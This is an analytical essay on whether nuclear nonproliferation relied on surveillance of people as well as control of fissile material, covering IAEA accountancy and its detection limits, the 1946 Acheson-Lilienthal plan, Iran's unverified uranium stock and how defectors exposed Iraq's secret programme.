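# How far nuclear nonproliferation depended on watching people as well as guarding fissile material

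## The claim that nuclear weapons were contained without policing people

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from states that do not already have them and from all terrorists and other private groups. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and by March 1946 a board of American consultants had drafted a plan to put the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under international ownership. That plan failed, and governments built a looser system over the next decades. By a simple count, the result looks good. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the number of states with nuclear weapons at nine and noted that no private group is thought ever to have had one.

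People who worry about other dangerous technologies often point to how nuclear weapons were contained. They argue that a bomb needs a rare material and governments locked that material up, so nobody had to watch people. Whether the nuclear regime worked this way is a historical question, and the answer may differ between parts of the regime.

The central agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, uses audits and site visits, called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Exporting countries agree what they will sell, and to whom, through bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.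 National police, customs, counter-intelligence and spy agencies also run background checks, open investigations and pass on tips, though the treaty gives them no role and most of their work stays secret.

### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. In practice, this material is either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. HEU is uranium in which at least 20 percent of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235; weapons typically use about 90 percent. Plutonium forms inside reactors when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. A bomb requires only a small amount of either material. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, the IAEA takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, or 8 kilograms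 of plutonium, as roughly the quantity from which someone might make a bomb.

Even that much is hard to get. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the rest is chemically almost identical to it, so separating the two takes a large and expensive plant. Plutonium is easier to separate because it is a different element from the uranium around it, but the maker needs a reactor and then a plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel. Chesney (1997), in *National Insecurity*, a law-review article on nuclear terrorism, judged the technology for either route extraordinarily difficult to hide.

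Chesney concluded by elimination that fissile material was the thing to control. He listed what a terrorist group would need: technical knowledge, money, equipment, transport, the will to go through with it, a way to make a threat credible, and fissile material. He then asked which of these a government could realistically deny. The knowledge was already in the open literature, at least some groups could get the money and equipment, transport was no great obstacle, and no punishment will deter everybody. That left fissile material, which was in his terms the chokepoint, a scarce input that every route to the dangerous product must pass through, so that controlling it controls the product. Roberts (1996), a US Marine Corps colonel, likewise called access to the material the "primary technical barrier" in *Nuclear Weapons-Grade Fissile Materials*, since the know-how was public.

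Secrecy did gain some time. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, estimates in its covering letter that the information diplomats would need merely to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped country as much as a year of a five-year bomb programme. Bostrom, drawing on the historian David Holloway, estimates that spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, saved the Soviet Union a year or two. A year or two mattered a good deal in 1949, but so short a delay was a weak basis for policy over the rest of the century.

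A terrorist group has to steal or buy fissile material because it cannot build an enrichment plant, but a patient state can build one. Roberts gives the example of South Africa, which made six bombs in about ten years, under sanctions and an embargo, with roughly 400 scientists and technicians and some $900 million. He concluded that controls on supply can slow the spread of nuclear weapons but cannot prevent it, and that governments had paid too little attention to why states want them.

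### "Easy nukes"

Bostrom asks what would have happened without the fissile material bottleneck. His thought experiment, "easy nukes", begins with a real event. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom then supposes that physics had turned out differently, and that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement were enough for a bomb.

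Szilard would first try secrecy, as he did in reality. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the idea. If he refused, they would have little reason to listen. Others would have the same thought anyway, and before long any inventive science student could work it out.

In this scenario, Szilard recruits Albert Einstein, they reach President Roosevelt, and the government bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. University departments close. The physicists who have lost their field try to guess what the dangerous secret is, and some of those who guess right talk. Employees at the government laboratories accidentally reveal details, spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves.

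In Bostrom's thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Once the method is known, the government can only restrict the ingredients. It couldn't eliminate metal, but it could halt glass production and seize windowpanes and batteries, though Bostrom thinks the political will for that would come only after several cities had been destroyed. Even then, broken glass would lie around for years and some people would hide their batteries. In the optimistic scenario, the state would enforce the ban with large rewards for informants, frequent police raids on private homes, and continuous digital monitoring, and people caught with the materials might be executed on the spot. In the pessimistic scenario, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

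If everyone owned the ingredients for a nuclear weapon, guarding them would amount to policing everyone. Bostrom allows that the danger would vary with how hard a bomb was to make. If a small one took five semi-skilled people a whole year, he thinks most cities might well survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would be far more dangerous than it is now. He uses the story to argue for much stronger policing against some future technologies. He says less about the actual past. He writes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard", and gives treaties and anti-proliferation work part of the credit for how few states have the bomb.

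### Who says that people could be left alone

In the thought experiment, common ingredients would have forced governments to watch everyone. It does not follow that scarce ingredients let them watch no one, as some readers conclude, because governments could have watched only some people. The conclusion could still be true, but it would need its own evidence, and it is hard to find an author who fully commits to it.

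Several writers come close to claiming that nuclear weapons were contained without policing people. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) thinks it fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium oxide and that the NPT controls its distribution, but he does not discuss how the treaty is enforced. Bill Joy (2000), who was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a similar point in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He wrote that nuclear weapons had needed rare raw materials, whereas he feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need "knowledge alone". But he mentioned "highly protected information" in the same sentence as the materials, and protecting information has always meant controlling the people who hold it.

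The law lecturer Karl Muth makes a much stronger version of the claim in *Open-Source Nukes* (2025). He argues that the scarcity and careful custody of fissile material are the main safeguard and that hiding the basics of weapon design is futile. He would even publish tested designs, so that rogue states have less reason to run their own dangerous experiments near populated places. This is a minority view, as he acknowledges. If he is right, much of governments' effort to keep physicists quiet was wasted. But his argument against secrecy is not a reason to stop checking the honesty of the guards, technicians and bookkeepers on whom careful custody depends.

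Chesney thought it unwise to rely on identifying likely nuclear terrorists in advance, because there is no single terrorist mentality to look for, and he expected such targeting to fall short unless intelligence agencies got lucky. He preferred "untargeted prevention", which means making a step that every plot requires hard for everyone. By itself, this is close to a chokepoint-only strategy, which tries to prevent misuse by controlling only the scarce input, without monitoring people. But much of his article concerns impoverished soldiers and scientists in the former Soviet Union whose inside access let them bypass what security there was. He pointed out that a buyer on the black market avoids the difficulty of production. The material's safety then depends on the people who have access to it, however scarce it is.

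The plainest statement of this claim comes from an opponent of strict controls on AI chips. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, a former adviser to the US government on chip exports, argues that authorities can confine uranium to power generation without monitoring the people who use the electricity, but that they can't restrict chips in this way. This is surely right about electricity users, but it doesn't address whether authorities had to monitor the engineers at enrichment plants or the firms that supplied the pumps.

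Those who want nuclear-style rules for chips mostly describe the nuclear precedent as involving more than guarding fissile material. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes inspections and material accountancy as its model, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that inspections and intelligence sources such as satellite pictures complement uranium tracking. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* predicts that chip rules would barely shift the balance between freedom and oppression, but it reasons from ordinary regulated industries such as drug manufacture.

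### The plan of 1946

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 made an early and careful case for the chokepoint argument, which its writers reached because they disliked the idea of policing. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that commissioned it. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the five-member board that wrote it. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, and three senior men from industry, including Chester Barnard.

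Like most people in 1946, Barnard and colleagues began with a ban on the bomb and a corps of inspectors to enforce it, but they gave this up after some weeks. They concluded unanimously that a ban controlled only by "inspection and similar police-like methods" offered no prospect of security. Later retellings can easily lose the word "only", which matters because the board, in the same pages, called inspection a vital component of any system. The board rejected inspection as a check on national nuclear industries that were otherwise free to do as they pleased.

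Some of the reasons were technical. Peaceful and military work follow the same path for most of its length, so an inspector in a lawful plant would have to judge what its owner meant to do with the product. The board gave more weight to the human difficulties. One estimate it cited was that guarding a single uranium enrichment plant of the wartime kind against diversion would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as accounts and instruments. They would also have to keep track of where scientists, many technologists and probably students were, and whom they worked for. The board thought that Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would, and that able people would not want the job. An agency that only policed would also soon know less than the people it was policing, and might not recognise a new type of plant.

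The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's solution depended on the fact that atomic energy required uranium. If it could come from clay or iron, the report said, protection would be vastly more difficult, an early form of the "easy nukes" scenario Bostrom described 73 years later. Since it could not, the report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, a metal from which reactors can breed bomb material. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and carry out the research on atomic explosives. Nations and private firms would keep the safer work, such as medical isotopes, small research reactors and certain power reactors, under licence.

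If no state may mine uranium, inspectors don't have to establish the purpose of each mine, as they would if states could mine for peaceful ends. Any mine a state runs is itself a violation, whatever the state intends. Barnard and colleagues therefore expected less checking to be needed, and hoped that once the Authority had firm control of the raw materials, it could do without elaborate inspection of anything else.

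The board expected some checking of people to continue. The Authority could take political considerations into account when it chose its operating staff. Its engineers would often visit licensed power reactors, nominally to give technical advice, which the board thought would work better than open inspection. If the Authority suspected a violation somewhere it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court and ask for access. The plan also relied on the hope that "denatured" plutonium would be very hard to use in weapons and could therefore go to national reactors under light supervision. However, the IAEA now treats almost all plutonium as usable in weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

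The Authority was never created. The United States took a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, the Soviet Union objected, and the talks ended in stalemate. The NPT, which followed two decades later, left mines, enrichment plants and reactors in national hands and relied on pledges backed by inspection, much like the arrangement Barnard and colleagues had thought hopeless. It has worked much better than they would have predicted. Perhaps they underrated inspectors, or overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb. Something besides formal inspection may also explain the difference, and an obvious candidate is that national intelligence services watched particular people.

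### Three grades of watching, and a test

"Watching people" can range from having job applicants fill in a form to putting a camera in every kitchen, so it helps to distinguish three levels.

- **Vetting** is checking and rechecking people who apply for or hold a sensitive post, with their knowledge. A technician at a plutonium store knows about the checks and can turn the job down.
- **Targeted investigation** is secret or open inquiry into particular persons or firms because something has drawn suspicion to them, for instance an odd order for specialised parts. Nobody asks for their consent, but the need for some ground of suspicion keeps the numbers down.
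- **Mass monitoring** is routine observation of a general population, most of whom have no link to the danger. The raids and digital monitoring in "easy nukes" belong here.

Some measures do not fit neatly into either vetting or mass monitoring. The 1946 board feared the tracking of scientists and students, which would have covered a whole profession without requiring suspicion of its members or giving them much choice.

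To find out how far the nuclear regime relied on watching people, one can ask of each part of it who was watched, who did the watching, what consent the people watched had given, and what the authorities would have missed otherwise. The inspection scheme of 1946 called for inspectors, many of them foreigners, to watch scientists, technologists and probably students. It required the consent of governments, though not of the individuals. Without this watching, the authorities would have missed diversions of material that the accounts alone would not reveal.

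The hardest and most important question is what the authorities would have missed had they not watched people. A background check that every employee passes may have deterred a thief or done nothing, so the existence of a measure does not show that the regime depended on it. The regime depended on watching people to the extent that, without it, some theft or secret weapons programme would have got further than it did, even with the same guards, seals and ledgers in place. Evidence for this is patchy, because security services tend to publicise their successes more than their failures, and a theft that someone decided against leaves no record. The most useful cases are those with dates that show which information reached the authorities first and whether it came from a measurement or a person.

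## How material accountancy works and where it stops

Material accountancy comes closer than any other part of the nuclear regime to guarding a substance without watching people. A plant's operator records how much uranium or plutonium the plant should hold and measures how much it does hold, and inspectors check both figures. If this had been enough, governments would have had little need to watch anybody. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares material accountancy with financial accounting. The comparison helps up to a point, but nobody can measure plutonium dissolved in acid and running through pipes as exactly as a bank can count its money.

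The rules follow a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under such an agreement, a state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful nuclear work. Mining and ore processing are exempt, and the full procedures start only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. The board of 1946 had wanted to start with the mines. States that have accepted the additional protocol, a supplementary agreement drafted in 1997, must at least tell the agency about their uranium mines.

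### One accounting cycle

The operator first divides the plant into material balance areas. Each is a space, such as a storeroom or a process line, where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves and establish how much is inside. Material moves in batches, and for each batch the operator records the weight of uranium or plutonium, the date, and where the batch came from or went. A second set of records covers the plant's operation, including how staff calibrated the tanks and instruments and what they did to trace any accidental loss. The operator must keep both sets of records for at least five years.

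The figures go to the national government, which has 30 days from the end of each month to report to the IAEA what entered and left each area. The book inventory, the amount that should be in the area, is the last measured stock plus receipts minus shipments.

At intervals, typically once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring everything actually present. The difference between the books and this measurement is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

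**MUF = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory**

Receipts include anything that adds to the stock, such as new plutonium formed in a reactor, and shipments include anything that reduces it, such as measured waste. A positive MUF means less material was found than the records show. The MUF can also be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium, because every term in the formula is a measurement and may be wrong.

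A MUF is more worrying at some plants than at others. In most reactors, the material sits in fuel assemblies that staff can count and identify one by one, so the MUF should be zero, and anything else points to an accounting mistake or a more serious problem. At plants that work with powder, liquid or gas, the agency expects a MUF other than zero because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks in filters and pipes, where staff can often only estimate it.

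Inspectors arrive during the physical inventory or soon after it. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count containers and measure a random sample of them. Gamma-ray and neutron detectors let them measure the contents without opening a container. When they need more precision, they send small samples of the material to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. They can also watch the plant's staff take samples and calibrate instruments, and obtain duplicate samples.

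The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, from 2022, gives a formula for the number of containers to measure:

**n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))**

The number of containers inspectors must measure depends on the number in the store (N), the acceptable chance of missing a diversion (β), and the smallest number of containers someone would have to empty to get the quantity of concern (D). Suppose a store has 200 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, and the inspectors want a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. Someone would have to empty four cans, so D is 4, β is 0.1, and the inspectors must measure 88 cans. A more careful diverter might take 200 grams from each of 40 cans. A sample of 12 would then very probably include one of them, but the inspectors would need an instrument precise enough to show that a can was a tenth short. In practice, they can use quick, crude measurements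 on many containers and slow, precise ones on a few.

Inspectors can't repeat all of this every week, so they use seals and cameras to preserve what they have already established. A seal shows whether someone may have opened a container, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Some seals are wire loops with unique markings, and others use an optical fibre and electronics that log every opening. Cameras record activity in storage areas. They may well film workers, but inspectors use them to follow the containers. Radiation detectors can count spent fuel as it leaves a reactor.

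Seals and cameras protect what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge". While the seals are intact and the cameras have run without a gap, inspectors can rely on an earlier measurement. A broken seal or failed camera does not prove that anyone took material, but inspectors have to measure it again to find out whether any is missing.

This work takes fewer inspectors than one might expect. For a plant with plutonium, the agreements cap routine inspection at 30 person-days a year times the square root of the number of kilograms it holds or handles. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year could receive at most about 2,700 person-days, or nine people working full time. The board of 1946 cited an estimate of 300 inspectors, but that was for a different kind of plant, so the comparison is rough.

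### How much material matters, and how soon

The agency defines a significant quantity, the amount it treats as enough for a bomb, as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. For uranium below 20 percent enrichment, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in manufacture.

Some critics think the significant quantities are much too high. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) repeated an argument by his organisation, the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, that the figures for plutonium and HEU should be cut to about an eighth. The group estimated that a country with little technical skill could make a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, from 6 kg of plutonium, and that a highly skilled one could make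 a 1-kiloton bomb from 1 kg. If so, a plant could lose enough plutonium for several small bombs before it lost one significant quantity.

The agency also has targets for how soon its inspectors should notice a diversion. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, published by the IAEA (2002), these timeliness goals depended on how close the material was to a weapon:

| Material | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
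|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or HEU | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU still in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else needed for a weapon. The agency may accept longer timeliness goals in states where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. In the 2022 edition, it still links inspection frequency to these goals, although it now tailors its plans much more to each state.

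Cochran accepted the estimate that turning metal into bomb parts would take 7–10 days. He calculated that Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He was therefore puzzled that the agency allowed a month between inspections, since a state could divert metal just after one inspection and finish the parts before the next. He also thought that even a month was too short for diplomats to stop a determined government after inspectors detected a diversion. This second objection is harder to meet with better inspection, because measurements can detect a diversion only after it has happened.

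The agency has not always met its goals. In 2000, it fully met its timeliness goals at 85 percent of facilities with plutonium or HEU, according to the think tank FDD (2017).

### The error in a large plant

Measurement error matters most in reprocessing plants, where workers dissolve spent fuel and separate out the plutonium. The agency expects a well-run plant to balance its plutonium account with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 percent.

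A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year processes roughly 800 tonnes of spent power-reactor fuel. One percent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the plant starts the year with 300 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and measures 290 kg at the end, the MUF is 300 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 290 = 60 kg. That is enough for seven bombs by the agency's own measure, but it is an ordinary result. Inspectors could not tell from this number alone whether plutonium had been diverted or a series of measurements had been slightly inaccurate.

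They therefore need a threshold above which they will treat the MUF as a warning. If the errors follow the usual bell curve and nothing is missing, the MUF will exceed 1.645 standard deviations, about 132 kg, in one year out of twenty. Setting the threshold there gives a false alarm rate of 5 percent. For a real loss to push the MUF over the threshold 95 percent of the time, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger than the threshold. The total is about 3.3 standard deviations:

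**3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg = 33 significant quantities**

Smaller losses have a fair chance of going unnoticed. The alarm would go off about 26 percent of the time if someone diverted 80 kg over the year, and about 6 percent of the time if they diverted 8 kg, which is hardly more often than if they had taken nothing. The agency generally prefers a false alarm rate nearer 1 percent, because a false alarm means telling a government that its plutonium is missing. That raises the reliably detectable loss to nearly 320 kg.

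The problem is much smaller in other plants. The expected uncertainty for an enrichment plant is 0.2 percent. If such a plant handled 10,000 kg of uranium-235 a year as low-enriched uranium, the standard deviation would be 20 kg and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 66 kg, a little less than the significant quantity of 75 kg. In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, the error hardly matters. Accountancy is weakest where there are large amounts of plutonium in liquid form, which is also where the plutonium is nearest to being usable in a bomb.

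Cochran similarly estimated that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert a significant quantity without detection in about a month, and that a state with a small pilot plant would need about a year. He wrote that such a state would probably escape notice "absent an informer".

### Shorter balances, seals and cameras

An obvious remedy is to close the books more often. Less plutonium passes through the plant in a month than in a year, so 1 percent of it is a smaller amount. For the same plant, with the same rates of detection and false alarm, the simple calculation gives these results:

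| Interval between balances | Plutonium handled | Standard deviation | Reliably detectable loss | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg | 33 |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 2.8 |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg | 0.6 |

This is the idea behind near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps detailed running figures and gives the agency access to them almost immediately. It clearly helps against a large, sudden diversion. The weekly figure is too low, however, because each balance also includes the stock inside the plant at the start and end of the period, and the error in measuring that stock does not shrink with the interval. If the tanks hold 300 kg and staff can measure it to within 1 percent each time, the reliably detectable weekly loss rises to about 15 kg. A running plant is also hard to measure, and operators have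 to estimate the contents of any equipment they can't measure directly.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 percent. To reduce that annual chance to 5 percent, inspectors would have to raise the alarm threshold, which would increase the smallest monthly loss they could reliably detect from 22 kg to about 28 kg.

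Someone who took a few kilograms every month would be harder to catch, because they might never cause a monthly alarm. Inspectors therefore add up the monthly figures and look for a trend. Random errors partly cancel out, so if all the errors were random, inspectors could reliably detect a total loss of about 76 kg over a year. But some errors are systematic. A badly calibrated instrument that reads 1 percent too high does so every month, and repeating the measurement does not help. If all the errors were systematic, the annual figure would be back at 264 kg. A real plant has both kinds, so the detectable annual loss is somewhere between these two figures, or between 9 and 33 significant quantities.

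Seals and cameras are more promising because they do not depend on the 1 percent measurement uncertainty. Once inspectors have measured finished plutonium and sealed it in cans, they do not have to measure it again for every balance. Cameras and radiation detectors can cover the ways out of the building. A government that could hide the loss of 100 kg in the books would still have to carry the material past the cameras and detectors or build a route around them, and inspectors check the plant against its declared design partly to find such routes. The uncertainty in the accounts therefore does not mean that 264 kg could disappear unnoticed from a plant under full safeguards.

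It is hard to say how much of the gap seals and cameras close. The agency treats them as a complement to accountancy, and when one of them shows something odd, inspectors settle the matter by measuring the material. In the liquid part of a reprocessing plant, that measurement has the same 1 percent uncertainty as before. The agency itself considers the deterrent effect of its work essentially impossible to quantify.

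Since the mid-1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces inside enrichment plants with cloth and analysed the dust. Marvin Miller, whose review Cochran quoted at length, judged that this had greatly improved the agency's ability to detect secret production of highly enriched uranium in a declared plant. He said inspectors still could not tell whether the operator was making more low-enriched uranium than it reported. None of these techniques works at a site the inspectors don't know about.

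### Missing material and the people who took it

The model agreement of 1972 defines the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The agency's technical conclusion must state how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area over a given period, with the margin of error. This conclusion does not identify who may have diverted the material.

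This was deliberate. Buechler (1983), who worked for the IAEA, said in the lecture *Objectives, Diversion of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA Safeguards System* to officials who ran national accounting systems that it was "not an objective of IAEA safeguards to determine who is responsible for any diversion". Buechler added that inspectors did not have to discover what the material was for either. The agreement covers diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so it is enough to establish that the material is missing.

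The system requires some inquiry into the causes of a loss. The operator must record the steps staff took to explain it, the state must send a special report without delay if the loss may exceed an agreed limit, and inspectors may check the explanations. They can do so by examining records, measuring material, testing instruments, using seals and cameras, and applying other objective methods, but they have no power to investigate an employee's debts, friends or travel.

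One reason is that the agency's suspect is the state. Buechler described the state as the potential diverter and said the chance that any given state would try was small but finite. It matters little which technician carried out a diversion that the government ordered, and finding a technician who acted alone is a job for the national police. In another of its publications, the IAEA calls itself an "objective international auditor", a role that does not usually include police powers.

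Governments also wanted limits on inspection, so the model agreement requires the agency to avoid undue interference in a plant's work, request only the minimum information it needs and protect commercial secrets. If a state objects to a particular inspector, the agency must propose another. For most routine visits, inspectors must give at least a day's notice at plants with plutonium and a week's notice at less sensitive ones, though some visits may be unannounced. This is a very light system when measured against the worries of 1946. Governments consent to it, and it imposes little on their employees because inspectors are interested in the plutonium rather than the workers.

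The arrangement is weaker when the thief is not a government. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that the concept of timely warning does not carry over directly from states to terrorists. If inspectors find that a government has diverted plutonium, other governments can threaten it or impose sanctions. That kind of pressure does not work on a terrorist group, which may also be able to hide for a long time. Recovering the material requires finding the people who have it, and well-kept records are of limited help with that. The records also depend on the honesty of the staff who keep them, some of whom may know exactly how large a loss the measurement error would conceal.

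### Iran's unverified stockpile

In Iran, the problem since June 2025 has been lack of access, far more than measurement error. The agency's figure for Iran's most sensitive stock is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If all of it is at 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has warned that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it if it chose to, while adding that this does not mean Iran has one.

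Inspectors have not verified this stock since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Under the agency's guidelines, they should normally check such material every month, so by the end of November 2026 they had missed about seventeen checks. For the MUF formula, they have a beginning inventory but no reliable figures for what has moved since and no ending inventory.

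Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained at a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November 2026 that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge for a year and a half. Grossi told the board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station. Bushehr was undamaged and runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, so inspectors are seeing the part of the programme that worries other governments least.

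Inspectors know even less about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day. The bombing began that day, and the inspectors never went. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a network of tunnels, but the agency told its members in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether there was nuclear material inside.

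Iran says it can't discuss the return of inspectors while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. It also says it remains committed to its safeguards obligations and will resume meeting them in full when legal and practical conditions allow. The four Western governments reply that there is no technical obstacle and accuse Iran of stonewalling. Whoever is right, the inspectors have no power to enter without Iran's cooperation.

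None of this shows that Iran has diverted anything. The uranium may still be under rubble where the inspectors last saw it. Even if they return, they may not be able to tell from the accounts whether any was diverted. If they found 400 kg, the missing 41 kg would contain almost exactly one significant quantity of uranium-235, and it might have been lost in the bombing or carried away beforehand. To tell which, the inspectors would need wreckage they could still measure, or someone who knew what had happened.

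The United States has already started looking for people who know about Iran's nuclear programme. In 2026 it offered a reward of up to $20 million for information, and Iran wrote to the IAEA with its concern about the offer.

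## How inspectors came to depend on informants, defectors and intelligence

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq twice a year to check the nuclear material it had declared, and the accounts were in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was building a uranium enrichment industry, partly on the site they inspected, and using uranium it had never reported.

The inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to see two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, estimated that these took up little more than a quarter of the site. Inspectors had no routine reason to enter the other buildings. The agency could in principle demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but it had never done so in any country. Davis and Kay, who later searched Iraq, add in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that no government had given the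 agency evidence to justify such a demand there. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services, and would probably have refused such evidence.

According to Davis and Kay, Iraq's secret programme may have cost $5–10 billion over ten years and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. It mainly used electromagnetic isotope separation, in which a strong magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter uranium-235 curves slightly more tightly than the rest. The United States used such machines, called calutrons, during the Second World War, then dropped them as wasteful. Iraq had cheap electricity, and export rules did not cover the parts. Its plant at Tarmiya was designed for 70 large separators, which could have made 15–30 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Eight were running when American bombing stopped the work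 in early 1991.

Intelligence services had also missed this part of the programme. They had followed Iraq's purchases for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, but American analysts had discounted calutrons as slow and inefficient, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. During the war, an American plane diverted from another mission happened to fire a few rockets at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of the building, which convinced the Americans that the building was important.

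### The engineer and the magnets

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to enter any site and question anyone. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found that the Iraqis had stripped the bombed buildings and scattered debris to hide what had been there. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a far larger power supply than such a factory would need.

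During that first visit, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled the country and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. Aerial photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors left. Veterans of the American calutron programme studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be magnet poles.

The second team looked for the magnets. Guards kept it out of one military camp for three days, and by then the camp was empty. On 28 June, the inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp. The guards refused them entry, but some of the team climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove round and photographed the magnets under fire from Iraqi security men. In July, Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium.

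Davis and Kay wrote that the engineer's testimony made it "much easier" to piece the puzzle together, which seems fair. The experts might have reached the same answer from the photographs and the power lines, but more slowly, while Iraq was moving the evidence every few days.

In June 1991, an American official told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that news of his defection might lead Iraq to put its remaining nuclear scientists under close surveillance, making it harder for American intelligence to reach them.

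### Personnel records, Hussein Kamel and interviews

In September 1991, acting on intelligence, a team of 45 inspectors entered two buildings in Baghdad at dawn on successive days to look for records of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. They found design reports for an implosion bomb in the first building, and purchasing and personnel records in the second. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days, where the inspectors read some of the papers to headquarters over the telephone. About 70,000 pages eventually reached Vienna.

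The inspectors used these records to learn about people as well as equipment. Payrolls and organisation charts showed who worked on the bomb and under whom, which gave the inspectors names to ask for in interviews. The purchasing files helped them trace foreign suppliers.

Iraq still withheld a good deal. In August 1995, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the military head of the weapons programme, defected to Jordan. Iraq then blamed him for the earlier concealment and handed over a large batch of documents. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, dates major revelations from his defection. Among other things, Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had begun a crash effort, which the war cut short, to extract highly enriched uranium for a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors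 had been checking.

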